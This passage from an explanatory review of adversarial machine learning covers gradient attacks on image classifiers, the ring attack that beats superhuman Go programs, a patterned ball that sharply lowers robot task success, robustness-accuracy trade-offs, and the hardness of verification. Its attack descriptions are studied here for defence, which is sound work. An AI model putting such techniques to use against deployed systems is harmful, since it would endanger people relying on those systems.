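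If the explanation is right, an attacker can find a harmful direction by calculating the model's slope once. On MNIST digits, with changes of 0.25 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, this method caused errors on 99.9% of images for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a neural network. Attacks should also transfer between models fitted to the same task, because those models should have similar slopes.

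Linearity explains how small changes add up, but it does not by itself make a model vulnerable. An attack succeeds when the permitted change is large compared with the evidence in each feature, and linearity does not explain why that evidence is so weak. If each weak feature in the toy model leaned towards the answer by 0.5 instead of 0.03, the averaging rule would be just as linear, but the same attack would leave its accuracy at practically 100%.

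Real networks are also nonlinear in ways that affect their robustness. Madry and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks trained to resist single-step attacks could remain vulnerable to attacks that took many small steps and recalculated the slope after each one. The extra steps would have made no difference if the networks had been linear.

### Geometry in high dimensions

In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. One network made no errors on millions of random points, but a search could find errors close to typical points. The paper proves that, in high dimensions, if a model misclassifies even a small fixed share of a sphere, most points on that sphere are close to an error.

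The bell curve gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose the inputs have independent features with standard deviation 1, and the model errs on a share μ of them. A theorem from the 1970s implies that at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r)

of all inputs lie within a straight-line distance r of an error. Setting this share to one half gives the distances below.

| Share of inputs the model gets wrong | At least half of all inputs have an error within |
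|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 |
| 0.13% | 3.0 |
| 1 in a million | 4.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0 |

For comparison, two random inputs with 10,000 features are typically about 141 apart. Greater accuracy provides very little protection in such a space, because reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a billion raises the limit only from 2.3 to 6.0.

The averaging rule in the toy model reaches this limit exactly. It errs on 0.13% of inputs, and a typical input is a distance of 3.0 from the nearest error, which is equivalent to changing each of 10,000 features by 0.03. No other rule using only the weak features could have the same error rate and keep its errors further from the typical input.

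Photographs do not follow a bell curve in the space of possible pixel values, so the theorem may not apply to them. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) says the theorem's relevance to real data is unclear and examines the question experimentally. The results support the view that dimension affects both whether adversarial examples arise and whether an attacker can choose which wrong answer the model gives. But Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the geometry of common image datasets allows much more robust classifiers than existing ones.

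Geometry also doesn't explain well why attacks transfer between models. It implies that each model has an error near most inputs, but not that two models have their errors in the same place. Shared features or similar slopes would explain why the errors coincide.

### Newer explanations

There is still no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that the cause may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, so a change to one feature partly changes others. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, Gorton and Lewis tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. Their results therefore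 don't show whether superposition makes full-sized networks fragile or merely tends to occur in fragile ones.

Another explanation is that models are reliable on realistic inputs and fail only on slightly unrealistic ones, for which they had no training examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) rejects this as a full explanation because in 2019 Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples among realistic inputs. It attributes the problem to the very high dimension of the set of inputs that a network places in each class, and argues that robustness may require reducing that dimension.

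These causes can act together, and wrong labels can add small regions of error. The relabelling experiment is the best evidence for any one cause because it could easily have failed. It shows that weak features contribute to these failures, but not how much.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The best Go programs have been stronger than any person for years. They learned by playing against themselves, so one might expect them to have found and corrected their weaknesses.

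In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. During training, the adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. In the games, it could only make legal moves.

Researchers first attacked KataGo, a Go program, with an adversary that got it to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected version.

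Training a new adversary against the protected version of KataGo produced a better attack. The adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo chooses moves by examining possible continuations, and more search normally makes it stronger. When it examines 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the ring attack. With ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

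The adversary loses to amateur Go players. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's, so it did not win by learning more about Go in general. It could make KataGo fail in nearly every game, yet three years of ordinary games had not revealed the problem. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

The attack also works against superhuman Go programs other than KataGo. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, playing without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

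KataGo's way of judging whether a group is safe works in normal games but fails on groups that form a ring. This failure resembles a shortcut and has little to do with tiny changes to an input.

### Attempts to harden the programs

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a hardened version of KataGo from May 2023.

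*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
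|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
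| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, the newly trained attacker won almost no games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, whereas the undefended program lost nearly every game at that setting. But the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games when KataGo searched far more positions per move, and training that attacker took about a quarter of the computing power used to train the program it was attacking.

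In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time. The next attacker then usually found a variation, such as a ring with a differently shaped group of stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, which suggests that KataGo had learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders against known ones.

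The transformer's losses are evidence against a suggestion by KataGo's developer that convolutional networks evaluate groups by a local method that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds such positions. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

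Go should have been a favourable case for robustness. The programs are far stronger than people, the attacker has few possible moves, and the defenders knew in advance what kind of attack to expect. Tasks without these advantages may be harder to protect.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). But the Go expert on Wang's team had won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. In August, the former champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark fits the earlier experiments, but neither it nor Shin's match measures how well current programs resist the ring attack.

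### A patterned ball in a robot's view

Attackers can also use physical objects to interfere with a model. Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a ball with a surface pattern that interferes with these models, and tested it in simulation and on real robots.

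With the ball in view, the robots' average task completion rate fell by between 31.2% and 39.9% for two models, Pi0 and RDT. In complex scenes, it fell to almost zero. The pattern disrupts both how the robots plan movements and how they execute them. The attacker does not have to touch the robot or break into its software, because the camera records the ball as part of an ordinary scene.

Any unfamiliar object might distract a robot, so the fairest comparison is with a plain ball of the same size in the same place. The difference in the robot's behavior between the two cases would measure the effect of the pattern, just as the toy model separates the effect of chosen changes from that of random ones of equal size.

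## Whether robustness costs accuracy

The weak patterns that an attacker exploits also help a model get ordinary inputs right. A model that ignored them would be harder to fool but might make more mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The disagreement concerns attacks, since models that are more accurate on ordinary inputs often also perform better under natural shifts.

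### Training against the worst case

The standard defence is adversarial training. If L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse, adversarial training adjusts the parameters θ to lower the average of the worst loss that a permitted perturbation can cause:

min over θ of E[max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)].

A training program alternates between the attacker's problem, the maximum, and the developer's problem, the minimum. For each batch of images, it calculates which change to each pixel would raise the loss fastest, takes a small step in that direction, trims any change larger than ε, and repeats this several times. It then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, say that the repeated search typically makes training more than ten times slower.

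On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues' ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 92.2%, and adversarial training lowered it more when they allowed larger changes to the images. One might expect the altered images to improve accuracy instead, because they are extra examples of changes that the model should ignore.

| Permitted change per pixel | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training |
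|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

Training on half altered and half unaltered images did not remove the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. At a perturbation size of 8/255, it raised clean accuracy by about five points but lowered robust accuracy by about four.

### A theorem with an unavoidable cost

These results could reflect a poor training method. Tsipras and colleagues therefore proved a theorem about their toy model, in which one strong feature is right with probability p and many weak features each lean slightly towards the answer, by η on average. If an attacker can shift every weak feature by 2η, a classifier with clean error R has a robust accuracy of at most

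R · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. These are the fragile and sturdy models compared earlier.

The proof uses pairs of inputs that look alike but have opposite true answers. In one such pair, the first input's true answer is −1 and its strong feature correctly points to −1, but an attack has made its weak features look like those of class +1. The second input has not been attacked. Its true answer is +1 and its weak features look like those of class +1, but its strong feature wrongly points to −1. No classifier can tell the two inputs apart, so any answer it gives is wrong for one of them.

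Inputs with this kind of conflict make up 5% of untouched cases but 95% of attacked ones. Suppose that, among untouched inputs, a classifier errs on a share v of those whose features conflict and a share u of those whose features agree. Then

clean error = 0.95u + 0.05v,

accuracy under this attack = 0.05u + 0.95v.

The second quantity can never exceed 19 times the first. To resist the attack, a classifier must rely on the strong feature whenever the features conflict, so it misclassifies the rare unattacked inputs where they conflict in order to classify the common attacked ones correctly.

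The argument applies to every classifier, however it was trained, including one built by someone who knows the distribution exactly, so more data would not help. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) contains a related theorem showing that adversarial training reduces accuracy on some mixtures of bell curves, even with unlimited data, but not on others.

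Against a weaker attacker, however, whose permitted shift is a third of η, the averaging rule loses only about two points of accuracy. The theorem therefore shows that making a model robust can unavoidably reduce its accuracy, but whether this is true for photographs depends on how much of the evidence in them an attacker can reverse.

### Splitting the robust error

Zhang and colleagues divide the robust error into two parts:

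robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the error rate on unaltered inputs. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that a permitted perturbation can make it get wrong, because they lie too close to the boundary between two answers. The fragile model has a natural error of 1% and a boundary error of 80%. The sturdy model has a natural error of 5% and no boundary error.

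The equation does not imply a trade-off, since both parts could be zero. It does suggest a way to control one if it exists. Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, minimises

E[L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in Δ of L(f(x), f(x + δ))].

The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered inputs. The second penalises any change the perturbation causes in the model's output, whatever the correct answer is. A larger β gives more weight to stability. Varying β on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of about 8/255, gave these results.

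| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first gains in robustness require little loss of clean accuracy, but later gains require much more. Between the first two rows, robust accuracy rises by about six points for each point of clean accuracy lost. Between the last two, it rises by a third of a point. On MNIST, where the permitted change was 0.1, going from the lowest β to the highest reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

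Zhang and colleagues also give a small example of a trade-off. They divide a line into strips of width ε whose correct answers alternate. A perfect classifier has no natural error but 100% robust error, because every point is within ε of a strip with the other answer. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% error on both measures. This example is weaker than the toy model because moving a point into the next strip changes its correct answer, so the trade-off comes entirely from scoring the perfect classifier against the point's original answer. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that mixing up definitions of robustness has led to claims that only appear to contradict each other.

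Whether this objection applies to the toy model depends on what its features represent. Suppose the answer is whether a patient is ill and the weak features are laboratory readings. Tampering with the readings does not change whether the patient is ill, so the original answer stays correct and robustness does reduce accuracy in this case.

### When the classes are far apart

The main argument against a necessary trade-off is that photographs may not resemble the toy model. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that if any two inputs with different correct answers are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and stays correct under every change smaller than r.

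The classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. If someone changes a picture of a cat by less than r, the changed picture is still less than r from the cat class and must be more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it "cat".

Yang and colleagues then measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

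| Image collection | Change commonly permitted | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every dataset, half the smallest distance between images of different classes exceeds the change that researchers usually permit, so the theorem applies to these images. It would stop applying to MNIST at a limit of 0.4, which was the limit for the certified model that Tramèr and colleagues examined. At that limit, some image is within 0.4 of two training digits from different classes, so no label for that image can be right for both.

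The two theorems are compatible because they make opposite assumptions about whether the classes overlap. In the toy model they do, because a bell curve extends without limit and the strong feature is sometimes wrong, so nearly identical inputs can have different answers. Yang and colleagues assume a gap between the classes that no input crosses. They conclude from their measurements that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

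That conclusion goes further than the measurements support. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and not the full distributions. A sample from the toy model would pass the same test, even though the theorem rules out any classifier that is both robust and highly accurate on new cases from that model. Suppose someone drew 50,000 examples from the toy model, with 10,000 weak features each. The closest two examples with different answers would be about 4.4 apart on this measure, because among so many noisy features at least one nearly always differs a lot. The sample would therefore look very well separated, since the attacker needs a shift of only 0.06.

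What the measurements do establish is that some classifier is perfect and robust on these particular images. It might achieve this by memorising them.

Human vision is evidence that a classifier of photographs can be both robust and accurate, because people recognise everyday objects well and small changes to the pixels rarely mislead them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a robust classifier can be accurate, but not that it can be as accurate as the best fragile one.

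### Flexible models

Another suggestion is that robust models lose accuracy because they are too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied classifiers that can draw a boundary of any shape between two classes. They proved that the boundary of the most robust classifier is close to that of the most accurate one. The distance between them is at most a constant times ε if the accurate boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners.

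Moving the boundary a small distance can still greatly reduce accuracy. In the toy model, moving it by 0.03 in each weak feature would cut the averaging rule's accuracy on one class from 99.9% to 50%. The constant in the smooth case also grows in proportion to the number of features, so the guarantee is weak for images with thousands of pixel values.

The result of Tsipras and colleagues covers all classifiers, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers. It would therefore also apply to a more flexible model.

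### A robust classifier can exist and still be hard to learn

Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, developers have to find it from a limited number of examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a problem where accuracy is easy to learn but robustness is practically impossible to learn, although a perfect robust classifier exists.

For a training set of 50,000 examples, the construction uses 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1, which allows about 4.2 million combinations, and a random table assigns an answer to each combination. The last feature is a tiny number whose sign indicates the answer.

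An ordinary model can be right every time by using the sign of the last feature, but an attacker can set that feature to zero with a tiny change. A robust model therefore has to learn the table, and one that learned all of it would be perfect. But 50,000 examples reveal at most 1.2% of the entries. Averaged over all possible tables, predictions for the rest are no better than chance, so no learning method can exceed about 50.6% robust accuracy. Each extra two-valued feature doubles the size of the table, so the data needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

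The amount of data needed can be much smaller. Prach and Lampert describe a 2018 study by Schmidt and colleagues in which a single example of bell-curve data is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

In a numerical example, each input has 10,000 features. Each feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 5, and which class has the positive average can differ between features. A simple learner reverses the signs of the examples from one class, averages all the examples, and uses the averages as weights. The attacker may shift each feature by 0.5.

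| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 56% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When a classifier is trained on one example, its weights are mostly noise. On a new unaltered input, the errors in the weights largely cancel, so the classifier is still accurate. But an attacker can push every feature against its weight, which makes the errors add up. Training on more examples reduces the noise, and the classifier becomes both accurate and robust. In the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, no number of examples would achieve this, because the attacker can reverse the evidence itself.

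### Evidence from real images

Prach and Lampert looked for signs of the same problem in CIFAR-10. They trained certifiably robust networks on subsets of different sizes, making more passes over the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy by about five points. One of their networks reached 61.7% with the full training set. At that rate, reaching 95% would take nearly seven more doublings, or about 100 times as many images, and the gains should shrink at high accuracy.

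They also tested whether CIFAR-10 contains faint but useful patterns. They removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on this remainder still classified about 85% of test images correctly. A small perturbation can wipe out such faint patterns, so a robust model has to do without much of the information that an ordinary one can use.

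Both studies of real images also found robust overfitting. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network that Yang and colleagues tested had a robust accuracy of 93.5% on training images and 43.5% on test images. We would expect such a gap if the network had too little training data. The gap does not prove that enough data would eliminate the loss of accuracy, because a robust network still could not use the faint patterns.

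Robust self-training is meant to provide more training data without paying for labels. The developer trains an ordinary model on the labelled images, uses it to label a large unlabelled collection, and then applies adversarial training to both sets. This can work because training an accurate labeller takes far less data than training a robust classifier. In the numerical case above, the classifier learned from a single labelled example could label twenty more almost without error, and those twenty would be enough to train a robust classifier.

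*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits this approach with improving the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The unlabelled images seem to matter more than the procedure. When Yang and colleagues ran a version of robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with labelled data only, clean accuracy was 0.4 to 1.6 points higher than with plain adversarial training, but robust accuracy was 1.8 to 3.9 points lower.

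### The cost in existing models

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but not what an ordinary model would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 robust image models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose entries date from 2018 to 2024. Where possible, it compares each robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture (arrangement of layers).

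| Test and permitted change | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to matched ordinary models | Mean gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

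Robust models were more accurate than their ordinary matches only on the second CIFAR-10 test and on ImageNet, and by at most 0.4 points. Nearly all of the robust models were therefore less accurate than their matches. The size of the difference is less certain because, for 94 of the 184 models with a match, Bunzel had to use a related architecture. Nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary model with the exact architecture.

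The gap of 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 is probably too large. Bunzel lists the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, as 20.21 points below its match. That implies the match scored 95.34%, which is the figure Bunzel gives for the matched architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier test. A typical ordinary match scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make this model's gap about 5.6 points. The average gap of 14.0 points over exact matches is safer, but it covers only ten models.

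Other differences between the models could narrow or widen the gaps. Some robust models, including about a quarter of those in the largest group, were trained on extra data, which would tend to hide part of the accuracy loss. The robust models' developers were competing on robust accuracy, so they may have given up more clean accuracy than they needed to.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%. The network that Tsipras and colleagues trained for the same limit in 2018 had 79.6% and 41.9%, so most of the early loss of accuracy was avoidable. The leaderboard model is still less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks from the same family, which score about 96%, and the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison, which scores 99.5%.

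The earlier calculation for the fragile and sturdy models shows when robustness is worth the lost accuracy. Compared with an ordinary network that has 96% clean accuracy and fails under every attack, the robust model is more accurate overall once attackers tamper with more than about 3% of inputs. The threshold is about 7% when the comparison is with the 99.5% model.

### How much of the cost comes from the method

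If two training methods use the same data and one gives better clean and robust accuracy, the other loses more accuracy than it has to. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports such a case on CIFAR-100, where training the same architecture with a different loss gave 2.5 points more clean accuracy and 1.1 points more robust accuracy than TRADES.

Yang and colleagues improved TRADES by adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, with β = 3, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout still scored higher on clean images, at 96.7%, so dropout reduced the loss in clean accuracy but did not eliminate it.

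Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, traced part of the loss in accuracy to particular training images. They picked out the borderline CIFAR-10 images, which the network misclassified after only a tenth of the usual perturbation. They then trained networks with weaker perturbations, or none, on those images and the usual perturbations on the rest. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitable weaker perturbation improved clean accuracy. When they weakened the perturbations on the other images instead, robustness fell sharply. Using full-strength perturbations on the borderline images therefore lowered clean accuracy and added almost no robustness.

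The choice of perturbation size matters in a similar way. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that a network trained on a mixture of sizes from zero to 8/255 had 92.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy of 80.4% at 2/255 and 43.5% at 8/255. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 is close to that of the 2018 network, but its clean accuracy is more than 12 points higher. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have used attacks of different strength.

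Model size may also affect whether adversarial training lowers accuracy. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026), training on a mixture of 80% ordinary and 20% adversarial examples lowered a small language model's accuracy on ordinary reading questions from 78.2% to 62.9%. A larger model trained on the same mixture gained 4.5 points on ordinary questions and 19.5 points on adversarial ones. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the results suggest that adversarial training does not reduce every model's ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount.

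### When adversarial training raises accuracy

Adversarial training can also improve clean accuracy when training data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of several image datasets. When the subsets were small, the adversarially trained networks were often more accurate than the normally trained ones, especially on MNIST. As they added data, the advantage shrank and then reversed.

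Adversarial training discourages a model from using faint patterns, whether they are accidental or real. In a small training set, many of these patterns are accidental, so ignoring them can improve accuracy. With more data, ordinary training can better separate the real patterns from the accidental ones, and ignoring the real ones then reduces accuracy.

The benefit also depends on whether a good model should ignore the permitted changes anyway. Making pixels slightly lighter or darker rarely changes which digit a handwritten image shows. With the full MNIST training set and changes of up to 0.1, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 29% to 95% with essentially no loss of clean accuracy, which was 99.36%, against 99.31% for the ordinary network. That difference is five images in 10,000 and could easily be luck. At a limit of 0.3, clean accuracy fell to 97.4%.

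### Do robust models see as people do?

Tsipras and colleagues presented early evidence that robust models rely on the same things as people, which might make lower accuracy easier to accept. They mapped which pixels most affected a network's loss. For ordinary networks the maps looked like noise, while for adversarially trained ones they followed edges and other features that people notice. When a large perturbation fooled an ordinary network, the image looked like a noisy version of the original, but when one fooled a robust network, the image often looked to people like the class the network predicted.

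Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested the idea more severely. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of the classifiers give different answers with high confidence, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers, with ten judging each picture.

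Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on about half of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. Exactly one of the two classifiers matches any given human choice, so the average across the pair has to be 50%. But no classifier came out clearly ahead of the others, although one that shared people's judgments could have agreed with them about 86% of the time, according to a simulation by Reznik and colleagues.

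Seventeen other robust classifiers give a fairer measure because they were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, the more robust classifiers did not agree with people detectably more often.

Robust training directly constrains a model's answers only near the training images, not for a picture somewhere between a lion and a race car. A model can therefore classify a photograph the same way after every small change and still place the boundary between classes somewhere different from where people would.

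Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary classifiers, so their results don't show whether robust models are closer to human vision than ordinary ones. Golan and colleagues compared the two in a 2020 study using smaller images, and people tended to agree with the robust model when it disagreed with an ordinary one. The early evidence still supports the modest claim that adversarial training moves models towards human vision, but current robust models remain well short of it.

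## Why robustness is harder to measure than accuracy

Most of the robust accuracies quoted so far come from attacks, and a better attack could lower any of them. Clean accuracy does not have this problem, because an evaluator can run the model once on each test case and count the correct answers. Robust accuracy depends on whether any permitted perturbation of a test case would make the model err, and finding out requires a search. That search is difficult even when everyone agrees on which perturbations to permit, which the next section discusses.

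A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. If each number can move up or down by up to 8, it has up to 17 possible values, so one image has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. No computer could try them all, and a random sample will usually miss the worst one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to measure average performance, but not the worst case.

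### Bounds from attacks and proofs

A successful attack shows that the model is not robust on that input, because anyone can run the model on the altered version and see the error. If the attack fails, either no permitted perturbation causes an error or the attack missed one. The share of inputs the model still gets right under attack is therefore an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no permitted perturbation changes the model's answer. If it succeeds and the answer is correct, the model is robust on that input. If it fails, the model may still be robust there, because most verifiers cannot find every proof. The share of inputs with a correct answer and a certificate is a lower bound:

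(inputs certified correct) / n ≤ robust accuracy ≤ 1 − (inputs broken) / n.

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 1,000 inputs. The model gets 300 wrong, either unchanged or under attack, and a verifier certifies another 450 as robust. The remaining 250 are undecided, so robust accuracy on these inputs is between 45% and 70%.

Testing more inputs would not close the 25-point gap between the bounds. Each bound, as an estimate for new inputs, has a sampling error of about ±3 percentage points. Testing 100,000 inputs would reduce this error to ±0.3 points, but the gap would remain the same if the proportions did. Only a stronger attack or a better verifier can narrow it.

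Many evaluations report only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the reported figure is 70%, the true figure could be 40%, with the attack finding errors for half of the inputs that have them, or zero, with the attack finding errors for only 30% of inputs.

### Why exact verification is hard

Many neural networks are built from units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If an evaluator knew which ReLUs were receiving positive numbers, the rest of the network would be linear arithmetic, and finding its worst output would be routine. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

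Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that no shortcut is likely to work for every network, because verification is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. "Fast" here means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows of such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

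The argument turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", and the task is to find out whether any choice of true and false values satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

The result is 1 if at least one of the three conditions holds and 0 if none does. The network adds the results for all clauses, so its output equals the number of clauses only when every clause is satisfied. If every input starts at 0.5 and can change by up to 0.5, asking whether any permitted change can raise the output to the number of clauses is the same as asking whether the logic problem has a solution.

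This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, and the check that Katz and colleagues added to enforce this would also accept 0.5. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal zero does work, because between 0 and 1 that happens only at the two ends. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one layer. Prach and Lampert note that even approximating a network's robust accuracy is hard.

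An NP-hard problem does not necessarily take exponential time. Many researchers had believed that 3-SAT does, but OpenAI refuted this in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The refutation has no practical effect on verification. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every problem that would fit in a computer's memory. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many arguments about hard problems can instead use a weaker hypothesis that remains plausible, which is that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with n variables in a time of about 2^(n^c) for any constant c below 1, such as 0.99.

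Verification is NP-hard in the worst case, but it can be much easier for particular networks. Katz and colleagues' program could often ignore most of a network's ReLUs. It proved several properties of prototype networks for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft. One property was that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. These networks had 300 ReLUs each, which makes them far smaller than most image classifiers.

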